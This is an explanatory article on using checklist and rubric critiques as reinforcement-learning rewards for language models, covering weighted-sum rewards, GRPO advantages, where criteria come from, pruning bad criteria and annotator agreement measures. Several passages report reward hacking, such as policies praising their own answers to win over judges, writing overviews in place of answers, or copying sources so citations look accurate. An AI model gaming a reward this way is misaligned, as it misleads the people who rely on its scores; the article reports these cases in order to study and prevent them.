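# Checklist-Based Critiques of Language Model Outputs as Reward Signals

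## What is a checklist critique, and how does it become a reward?

A checklist critique assesses a language model's answer against a list of criteria. For each criterion, a second language model decides whether the answer meets it and usually gives a short reason. The number of criteria met, with more weight on the important ones, can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model (the policy) produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), an experiment with one of NVIDIA's open models, reinforcement learning with checkable or rubric-graded rewards is now "a standard stage of post-training", the training that follows a model's initial learning from large amounts of text.

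### Where the number comes from

Reinforcement learning uses a great many answers, and each one needs a score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each prompt, so one pass through its 20,000 medical prompts would require about 320,000 scores. People cannot score answers that quickly, so the scores have to come from an automatic procedure. Three such procedures were in use before rubrics.

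The cheapest way to produce a reward is to check the final answer. The reward is 1 if a mathematics result matches the known answer or a program passes its test cases, and 0 otherwise. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) gives low cost and high reliability as the main advantages. But the method only works for tasks whose answers can be checked this way. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, lists mathematics and competition coding as typical examples, and says that writing a research report usually doesn't qualify. Replying to a worried patient doesn't either. Even when the final answer can be checked, the method misses what *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls "spurious reasoning", where a faulty argument reaches a correct result.

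For tasks without an answer key, the reward traditionally comes from a model trained on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the model learns from many such comparisons to predict a single score for any new answer. Training a language model against that score is the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The comparisons are expensive to collect, and Gunjal and colleagues point out that such reward models tend to overfit to answer length, formatting quirks and the annotators' biases. Shan and Shao (2026) also object, in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, that it is hard to tell from the score why a particular answer was rated low.

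A developer can also skip the human comparisons and ask a capable language model to rate each answer as a whole from 1 to 10. A rating on an ordered scale like this is called a Likert score. Gunjal and colleagues trained one of their baseline models on such ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. However, the rating model has to work out again for each answer which criteria to apply and how to weight them, and two answers with quite different faults may both get a 7.

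Scoring with a rubric is still automatic, but the criteria are written down, so people can read and correct them before training begins.

### Terms

Papers use the terms *rubric* and *criterion* in different ways. Here, a rubric is a written set of criteria for judging an answer, often with weights and descriptions of score levels. A criterion is one item in a rubric, and a reader should be able to judge it without looking at the other items. Chen and colleagues include this independence in their definition, which requires criteria to be written in explicit natural language, organised in some way, divided into mutually independent units, and open to independent, reproducible checks. Real rubrics often fail to keep their items independent. For example, "recommends going to hospital" and "recommends going to hospital today" are two items, but any answer that meets the second also meets the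 first.

The same survey distinguishes three types of rubric, following educational assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately (e.g. clarity and accuracy, each from 1 to 5), and an atomic rubric consists of minimal yes-or-no questions. A *checklist* is an atomic rubric.

A *verdict* is the score given to one answer on one criterion, and the *judge* is the language model that returns verdicts. A *justification* is the reason for a verdict, and ideally points to the passage the verdict is based on. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and a single criterion, and returns a structured record with a yes-or-no field and a short justification. It handles each criterion in turn with a new call, which is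 slow for long rubrics. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) instead obtains all the verdicts on an answer from one batched call.

A *critique* is a written assessment of an answer's faults or merits, usually ending in one or more scores. It can be a set of verdicts with justifications or free prose with a mark at the end. A *critic* is a model trained specifically to assess answers, whereas a judge may be any general-purpose model with a suitable prompt. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses an 8-billion-parameter critic trained to imitate the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model. It only labels each criterion "met" or "not met". In reinforcement learning, "critic" also has an older meaning, a network that predicts how much reward to expect.

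A score's *reliability* is how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same answer agree, and its *validity* is how well it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A judge that always rewards long answers may be perfectly reliable but hardly valid.

### The basic reward

The usual way from verdicts to a reward is a weighted sum. For a prompt *x* and an answer *o*,

$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

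where *z* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not, and *w* is the weight of the criterion. The divisor adds up the positive weights only. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) both start from essentially this formula.

Suppose that someone writes: "My father takes a blood thinner and has just hit his head. What should we do?" A checklist for this prompt might contain three criteria:

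1. The answer advises emergency medical assessment now (weight 3).
2. The answer explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding in the brain (weight 2).
3. The answer lists warning signs to watch for on the way (weight 1).

The positive weights add up to 6. An answer that meets the first and third criteria earns (3 + 1)/6 = 4/6. An answer that meets the first two earns (3 + 2)/6 = 5/6, which is higher because the explanation has a larger weight than the list of signs.

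Negative weights penalise faults. Suppose a fourth criterion, "the answer recommends aspirin for the headache", has a weight of −2. The second answer, if it also recommends aspirin, drops from 5/6 to 3/6, and an answer that only recommends aspirin scores −2/6. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase such pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that every weight is above zero, and divide by the sum of all the weights, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

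Gunjal and colleagues also observe that automatically checking a final answer is a special case of this formula, with one criterion of weight 1 and a verdict from a string match or a test run. Such a check has only two possible outcomes, while a rubric can have more. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) counts a rubric's possible outcomes by multiplying together the number of levels of each criterion, provided that no two combinations add up to the same score. The three yes-or-no criteria in the example give eight combinations but only seven scores, because an answer that meets only the first criterion earns 3/6, and so does one that meets only the second and third. Training cannot distinguish these two answers, although the second never tells the family to seek help.

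### From rewards to relative credit

A reward of 4/6 is neither good nor bad in itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, decides the matter by comparison. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and each answer receives an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

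An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group of *G* answers, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread). Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an answer's value matters relative to other answers to the same prompt, and each token (word or word fragment) in an answer gets the same credit. A bad sentence therefore lowers the credit of the good sentences around it.

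Four sampled answers to the question about the blood thinner, scored on the three positive criteria, might come out like this:

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 4/6 | −0.45 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 5/6 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 only | 3/6 | −1.34 |
| D | 1, 2 and 3 | 6/6 | +1.34 |

The average is 4.5/6, so answer A, which scored 4/6, becomes slightly less likely. All four answers advise emergency assessment. Removing that criterion from the rubric changes the rewards to 1/3, 2/3, 0 and 3/3 but leaves the four advantages unchanged. The criterion carries half the total weight but has no effect on this training step, because subtracting the average removes whatever the answers have in common. A criterion that every answer fails has no effect either. *Rubric-Grounded RL* states the general rule that the advantage changes in proportion to the weighted differences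 in verdicts between the sampled answers.

When all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, none of them has any advantage, and the compute used to sample and judge them is wasted. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which applies GRPO to formal mathematics, therefore collects samples with a non-zero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. The heart-medicine experiment makes variation within the group the first requirement of its reward design. The problem grows during training because an improving policy passes more and more of a fixed list, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives this as a reason for letting the rubric change along with the policy. Deleting every criterion that the policy currently passes would be rash, however, because the first criterion above regains its full weight as soon as one answer in a group fails to tell the patient to go to hospital.

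Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a criterion's weight matters only relative to the other criteria that vary in the same group. If the answers differ on only one criterion, and half pass and half fail, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether that criterion has a weight of 3 or 1. The advantages also stay the same whether a pitfall has a negative weight or is phrased positively, as long as the judge's verdicts on the two wordings are consistent, because the change only shifts and rescales every reward in the group. Lambert's textbook notes that the division favours prompts whose answers vary little, and that researchers proposed in 2025 to leave it out, although this weakens the signal from questions that the policy almost always gets wrong.

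### Origins

The word "rubric" comes from education, where, according to Chen and colleagues, rubrics turned a teacher's implicit sense of quality into criteria that another marker could apply. Researchers first applied the idea to language models to evaluate them. In 2023, the benchmark MT-Bench used a strong model to give overall ratings, and the method G-Eval used a model to score several dimensions separately. By 2025, HealthBench was grading answers in 5,000 clinical conversations against criteria written by physicians.

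Shan and Shao name two earlier training methods, neither of which used a new list for each prompt. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, used a fixed list of natural-language principles to guide a model's feedback on answers, and this feedback replaced many human preference labels. Rule Based Rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024, turned composable written rules directly into rewards, chiefly for safe behaviour.

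Researchers began training models on checklist scores in 2025. Viswanathan and colleagues extracted a checklist from each user instruction and used the weighted scores to decide which of two answers the policy should prefer. Gunjal and colleagues used scores from prompt-specific rubrics directly as rewards in GRPO, and in medicine and science their policies did better than policies trained on a single overall rating. Research on the weaknesses of this approach soon followed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, examines policies that raise the measured reward without a matching gain in quality.

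### Documented use in production models

It is harder to establish how far companies rely on rubric rewards, because the evidence comes from their own technical reports. The clearest early case is the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Moonshot AI used automatic checks for mathematics, logic and code, and a "Self-Critique Rubric Reward" for open-ended prompts. K2 writes several answers, then acts as the critic and compares them in pairs against three sets of rubrics: core rubrics that express the assistant's values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that the company's data team wrote for particular instructions. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own priorities. The comparisons produce a ranking without using a fixed weighted sum. Moonshot also keeps updating the critic with answers to checkable prompts, in the hope that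 better judgement on mathematics and code will improve its judgement on subjective questions.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the method from conversation to coding agents, search agents and generated artefacts. The scores come from generative reward models, which are language models that assess an answer by writing text. Moonshot AI stresses that these models give fine-grained evaluations and are not "binary adjudicators", so the reward uses rubrics but not strictly a checklist. Moonshot AI uses several alternative rubrics for different task contexts to keep the policy from overfitting to any one of them.

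DeepSeek made a similar choice for hard-to-verify tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing conventional preference-trained reward models with "rubric-guided RL data" and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as that reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and requires little human annotation, but its description of the method does not include a comparison with a separate judge. The rewards are used to train specialist models with GRPO. The final model then learns by imitating more than ten of these specialists, so any influence the rubrics have on it is indirect.

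*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes general reinforcement learning that combines deterministic rules, learned outcome reward models and generative reward models that return "scalar or structured evaluations". The structured evaluations could involve rubrics, but the report does not describe the reward that way. It does describe rubrics in the preparation of training tasks, where an agent revises synthetic command-line exercises according to manually defined criteria, and checklists in the evaluation of finished web projects. Of the three companies, two document rubrics as part of the reward, and neither describes the simple weighted sum that most of the research literature builds on.

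## Where do the criteria come from?

The checklist for the man on a blood thinner had three criteria, and another writer might well have picked different ones. A policy earns no reward for a quality that the checklist omits, so the source of the criteria limits what training can achieve.

### Experts

The most trusted criteria come from experts in the field. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth a whole number of points, with negative points for failures such as overlooking a warning sign.

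One general list for all conversations would take much less work than separate criteria for each. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested how much accuracy would be lost. They had several language models tell a physician's answer from a deliberately bad one, using either no criteria, five general headings such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria that many conversations share, or criteria specific to the conversation. The models chose correctly most often with the specific criteria. With the general ones, they often passed both answers, which produced ties. The test slightly favors the specific criteria, because Dhole and Agichtein made the bad answers by having a model follow rubrics from unrelated conversations, and such answers naturally miss items on the right rubric. But Gunjal and colleagues also found that, in training, a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than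 a rubric for each prompt.

Experts have also written rubrics specifically for training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) collected rubrics with about 10 criteria for each everyday prompt and about 18 for each problem in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. The annotators had to write criteria that did not overlap, could each be checked objectively, and together covered everything a good answer needs. The training set had only 3,364 prompts, about a sixth of the 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used.

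### A reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues reached that number by having a language model write the criteria, using a reference answer to each prompt in place of an expert. They required each rubric to reflect expert knowledge of the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions that a correct answer needs, to cover several kinds of quality and include common errors, and to mark some criteria as more important than others. Each criterion also had to be possible to judge on its own, without specialist knowledge.

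The model returns 7 to 20 items, with an average of 7.5, and gives each item one of four labels: *Essential*, *Important*, *Optional* or *Pitfall*. When the reward is a weighted sum, these labels become weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

A sample rubric in the paper shows how much the criteria depend on the reference answer. The prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total of 780 units, then recommends starting with about 150 as a precaution, so "about 150" becomes an Essential criterion. If the reference is wrong, the rubric will reward the same mistake. The rubric also has separate items for applying the formula and showing the calculation, so a policy gets credit twice for much the same work.

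The other prompt is a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and its reference answer is a single sentence. The model still produced seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the question or from the model's own knowledge. The question contains the word "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one criterion, labeled Important, requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers change solubility. An answer that points out that immulcifiers don't exist would probably fail this criterion.

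### Does the author matter?

HealthBench has both physicians' rubrics and reference answers, so Gunjal and colleagues could directly compare rubrics by different authors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, changing the training signal each time, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 other prompts.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
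| Synthetic rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Likert score from a judge that sees the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Likert score from a judge that does not | 23.9% |
| Imitation of the expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating from 1 to 10. The figures therefore compare what the rubrics contain and do not test the weighted sum.

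Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" the Likert score with a reference. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, and the table gives one score per method without error bars. Elsewhere the paper lists 32.4% for rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote without references. That differs by 0.4 points from the weakest variant's score, though the set-up looks nearly the same, so a 0.3-point gap doesn't support the word "significantly". The rubrics did reach their score with less information, since only the Likert judge saw a reference. They scored 8.1 points higher than the Likert judge without one.

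The physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than the synthetic ones with references, which is surprising because the test uses physicians' criteria. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, human-written rubrics beat synthetic ones on seven of nine measures, with a win rate of 46.4% against 39.5% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. However, o3-mini wrote those synthetic rubrics, apparently from the prompts alone. In the table, the physicians' rubrics also beat synthetic ones written without references, by 34.8% to 32.0%. Together, the two studies suggest that a good reference answer can supply much of what an expert would put into a rubric, and that a model working without one falls short.

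Leaving out the Pitfall items did not change the score (37.2% either way). Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make. Leaving out the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

### The instruction and some bad answers

A model can find criteria by looking at real mistakes. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of extracting a checklist when there is no reference answer. In the direct method, a model reads the instruction and lists its requirements as yes-or-no questions. In the candidate-based method, four small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) first try to answer the instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads their attempts, writes a checklist of ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100.

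The researchers rated both kinds of checklist by hand for 50 instructions. The candidate-based checklists scored 90 for atomicity (one requirement per item) against 68 for the direct ones, and the researchers preferred them overall in 56% of cases against 38%. GPT-4o's ratings for 500 instructions also favored the candidate-based checklists, but gave both kinds about 99 for atomicity. The two sets of instructions differed, but a gap this large between the manual and GPT-4o scores suggests that a model rarely detects items that combine several requirements. Using bad answers to write the checklist raised the score for comprehensiveness from 74 to 82 in the manual ratings but lowered it from 69 to 65 in GPT-4o's.

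Viswanathan and colleagues used the candidate-based method to build WildChecklists, a set of checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. In early training runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The team therefore added the same requirement to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. The response must address the request directly without off-topic material, and its tone must suit the context. Combining these two criteria in one item breaks the team's own rule of atomicity.

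To test how closely model-written criteria match an expert's, Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B, an open model, write rubrics from HealthBench conversations alone. The rubrics shared little wording with the physicians' criteria, and a second model that compared meanings gave only moderate scores. The match improved when the prompt included physicians' rubrics for similar conversations. Low similarity doesn't prove that a rubric is bad, because two physicians could also write different good lists, but Dhole and Agichtein conclude that the untrained model missed much of the clinical detail.

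### The difference between two answers

Human preference datasets already contain pairs of better and worse answers, so researchers can ask a model what separates them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, call this contrastive rubric generation. They give a model a prompt and several ranked answers, and it writes two types of criteria. *Hard rules* are explicit demands in the prompt, such as a word limit. *Principles* are qualities that the prompt doesn't state, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pairs again using the rubric, and the researchers keep a rubric for a pair only if the model picks the preferred answer.

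This filter is only as reliable as the preferences it uses. For its scientific and medical prompts, *OpenRubrics* had several models write answers, ranked them with two existing reward models, and took the best and the worst. The resulting criteria may just describe what those reward models score highly, including long answers. The filter can't remove such criteria, because it checks them against the same ranking.

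*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step between the comparison and the criteria. A model first describes each answer separately on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, and must quote evidence for every judgement. If the user wrote "no python code", for example, the model quotes that constraint and the Python code that violates it. A model then condenses the differences between the two descriptions into a short rubric. The quotations make it harder for the model to invent a difference, but they don't show that the difference was the reason for the preference.

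### Rewriting a vague criterion

Whatever the source, the first draft of a criterion is often too vague to use. Under the four rules in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a criterion should state clearly what counts as a pass, need no outside reference, test a single requirement, and make sense without the other criteria. The judge in their system sees only the answer and one criterion, not the original question, so a criterion such as "recommends the right course of action" would be useless.

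Suppose that someone adds this criterion to the checklist for the blood thinner: "The answer gives safe and complete advice about medicines." An answer can be safe without being complete, and "complete" refers to a list that exists only in the author's head. A usable version spells the list out:

1. The answer tells the family not to give the father aspirin or ibuprofen for the pain.
2. The answer tells the family to give medical staff the name of the blood thinner and the time of the last dose.
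3. The answer leaves the decision about the next dose of the blood thinner to medical staff.

Two judges are now much more likely to agree, and a low score shows what is missing. However, a sensible warning about some other medicine might have counted towards the vague criterion but gets no credit under the new ones.

### Finding bad criteria

A well-worded criterion can still be harmful, and the harm is hard to detect just by reading the criterion. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models which version was better. When they compared the rubrics' text, the two models chose correctly less than half the time in five of six tests, and only 15% of the time in one test. When they compared answers written to satisfy each rubric, they chose correctly 65% to 91% of the time.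 Most methods for finding bad criteria therefore apply them to sample answers.

**Criteria that point the wrong way.** Tkachenko and colleagues collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, and have the judge apply each criterion three times to every answer. They then calculate

$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

where *p* is the share of "met" verdicts for the criterion *c*. A negative value means that the weak model's answers pass more often, and Tkachenko and colleagues delete any criterion below −0.10. With so few answers, this is a harsh rule. If the weak answers pass all nine checks and the strong ones fail just two of fifteen, the value is 13/15 − 1 = −0.13, and the criterion goes. The rule could therefore remove a criterion about something that strong models tend to forget, which would be among the most useful ones for training them.

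Wording can also reverse a criterion's effect. Gunjal and colleagues mean to phrase their pitfalls positively, but the one in the bicarbonate example begins "Does not mention the risks". Because its weight is positive (0.9), that item would reward an answer for leaving the risks out.

**Some criteria are met by every answer**, so both models pass them 100% of the time. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend leaving out any criterion that all existing models would pass, because each one costs money to check and adds noise. Applying this rule strictly would also remove safeguards, such as checking that an answer advises seeking emergency assessment. Even an evasive answer can satisfy some criteria, such as "acknowledges that the situation may be serious". Tkachenko and colleagues use a language model to find and delete these.

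**Redundant criteria.** *CDRRM* randomly deleted a few criteria from each example in an existing rubric dataset and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy, 95.65% with the full rubrics, changed by at most 0.42 points. *CDRRM* takes this as a sign that many of the criteria repeat one another. It could also mean that the model relies mainly on the two answers it is comparing and makes little use of the rubric.

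A language model judge can't reliably check some criteria, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. For these, Viswanathan and colleagues have a model write a short program and average the program's result with the judge's score. A program can't check a subjective item like "is engaging", so that item has to be rewritten or dropped.

**Unnecessary criteria.** In an example from Yang and colleagues, the correct answer is "Canberra", and the rubric weights three criteria equally, one for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style scores 2/3, while a correct answer in the wrong style scores 1/3.

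Yang and colleagues add a criterion to the rubric only if meeting it improves the answer in two tests. In the first, they edit a good answer so that it violates the criterion and check whether it gets worse. This test alone can let through unnecessary criteria. Their example asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing the steps from a good answer leaves only the letter of the correct option, which is clearly worse, so the criterion looks useful. In the second test, a model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and then edits it to include two steps. The edit doesn't improve the answer, so the criterion is unnecessary.

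### Revising criteria during training

All of these checks take place before training and use answers from other models, but the policy develops its own patterns as it trains. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion, worth 9 points, is that the answer mentions that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, and both get full marks. Policies have also learned to praise their own answers with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant", which some judges accept as accurate.

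At every training step, OnlineRubrics pairs eight answers to each prompt from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A model lists the differences within each pair and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight remain after duplicates are removed, and these are added to the human-written criteria for that step. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone to about 55%. It was 48.1% when the model wrote new criteria from single answers instead of pairs. Part of the gain comes from longer answers, since the length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to about 31%.

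*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. A good rubric for such a report requires facts that the rubric's author may not know, so the system first searches for relevant documents, and a model uses them to write the initial criteria. During training, the model reads the policy's latest reports and adds positive criteria that reward useful findings missing from the rubric, and negative criteria that penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. After each step, the system deletes the added criteria on which all the reports score the same, and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores vary most. The initial criteria stay for the whole run, so this pruning can't remove the rubric's basic requirements.

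Shao and colleagues tested the two parts separately. Before this training, the model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. After 500 steps with fixed criteria, it reached 56.7 if the criteria came from a search, 55.6 if a model wrote them from memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric for all prompts. Nearly all the improvement came from a single benchmark, on summarising scientific literature. In a longer run, adding new criteria during training raised the score by up to 2 more points, and the advantage grew over time. The criteria don't have to come from a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, wrote the criteria and did the judging, the gain after 1,000 steps was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when two versions of GPT-4.1 did.

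If the rubric changes during training, a score of 0.8 late in training may mean something quite different from 0.8 at the start, so progress has to be measured on a fixed test. Rezaei and colleagues test with human-written rubrics that contain none of the new criteria. Shao and colleagues report that higher reward in training did not always bring better benchmark results.

### Can a fixed rubric be complete?

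Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist as complete in principle: an answer is acceptable if, and only if, it meets every item. Rezaei and colleagues show what happens when a rubric falls short of this. They assume that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, some of them in the rubric and some missing from it. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

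The left side is the distance between the training step that a complete rubric would produce and the step that the actual rubric produces. On the right, the square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters, and the last term is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria. Every correct addition to the rubric lowers this upper bound on the error. However, the proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct and correctly weighted, so the formula does not account for the error that a bad new criterion introduces.

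It is also doubtful that a full set of true criteria exists before anyone has seen the answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks. Most were checking a model that picks out well-known people and organisations from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading kept changing their criteria, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also gave some outputs a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

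The practitioners had at most 40 minutes for the task, so their criteria might have settled with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the practitioners were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme while grading exams. But revision doesn't always improve the criteria, and the grades alone don't show whether the two practitioners had discovered that their rule was too strict or had merely got used to the model's mistakes. Automatic revision carries the same risk whenever the new criteria come from the policy's own answers.

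Comparing answers can also leave gaps in a rubric. Rezaei and colleagues instruct their model to base new criteria on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge, so if no answer tells the family to report the time of the last dose, no comparison will reveal that this advice is missing. Tkachenko and colleagues look for such gaps directly by having a model write an answer that satisfies every criterion in the rubric. A second language model acts as reviewer and, given only the question and that answer, lists what a good answer would still need. A second round of additions and deletions brought the rubrics closer to those of experts, so the first round had not found everything. Advice that neither the writer nor the reviewer produces will still be missing from the rubric.

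## How far do human annotators agree when they apply a rubric?

Even if a rubric leaves out nothing important, two people can apply it to the same answer and reach different verdicts. The first criterion for the man on a blood thinner was "The answer advises emergency medical assessment now". Suppose an answer tells the family to phone his doctor straight away and to go to hospital if he becomes drowsy. One annotator passes it because an immediate call to a doctor is urgent medical advice. Another fails it because the family may now wait at home for the drowsiness. Such disagreements matter even though a model gives the verdicts in training, because developers usually test that model against human verdicts, and where people disagree, there is no single right verdict to use.

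### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of verdicts on which two annotators coincide. It is easy to read, but two annotators who both say "met" nearly every time would agree often even if they gave their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall proportions of "met" and "unmet" but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

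The correction makes a large difference when one verdict is much more common than the other. In both columns below, two annotators judge 100 criteria and disagree on eight. Each annotator says "met" for four of those eight.

| | Mostly met | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 90 | 46 |
| Both say "unmet" | 2 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
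| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Macro F1 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

In the first column, each annotator says "met" 94 times and "unmet" 6 times, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887) = 0.29. In the second, each says "met" 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.84.

The low value reflects real disagreement about which outputs fail, though it is sometimes treated as a quirk of the formula. Each annotator in the first column found six failures, and they had only two in common. That is a concern for anyone who wants the rubric to catch failures. The value is also very unstable. If one annotator changes a single verdict so that they share three failures, kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.42, while the same change in the balanced column raises it only from 0.84 to 0.86.

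In *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two annotators and a model judge checked 200 reasoning traces against four pass-or-fail criteria. Each trace records how a player in a deception game works out who is lying. On coherence, both annotators passed all 200 traces and the judge passed 199. Each annotator therefore agreed with the judge on 99.5% of traces, but kappa was exactly 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. Kappa between the two annotators was undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero when both annotators pass every trace.

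Saad and colleagues therefore also report PABAK, a variant that sets chance agreement to 0.5. It equals 2*P*ₒ − 1, so it is just percentage agreement on another scale. PABAK is 0.99 for the annotators and the judge on coherence, and it would be 0.84 in both columns of the table. But a high value can't show that the annotators would have recognised an incoherent trace if they had seen one. Testing that requires a sample with more failures.

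Work on rubrics often uses macro F1 because it suits comparing a judge with a human reference. For the verdict "unmet", precision is the share of one rater's "unmet" verdicts that the other rater also gave, recall is the same share with the raters swapped, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "unmet", giving them equal weight however rare either verdict is. In the mostly-met column, the two F1 scores are 0.96 and 0.33, so macro F1 is 0.65. Random verdicts at matching rates would give 0.5, so this score is only 0.15 above chance.

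*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of responses to users who show signs of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 because kappa handles class imbalance better. That is a good reason to avoid F1 computed for only one verdict, such as "met". The choice between kappa and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for both verdicts, hardly matters, because macro F1 is exactly (1 + κ)/2 when both raters say "met" equally often and slightly lower otherwise.

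When a criterion has more than two levels, some disagreements are larger than others. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so on a four-point scale a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Suppose two annotators use all four levels equally often, match exactly on 60 answers out of 100 and differ by one point on the other 40. Ordinary kappa is 0.47, and weighted kappa is 0.84. The weighted version suits ordered scales, but its values are not comparable with unweighted ones.

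Cohen's kappa handles only two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and the user chooses a measure of disagreement that suits the rating scale. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha when some ratings are missing or some annotators contribute more than others.

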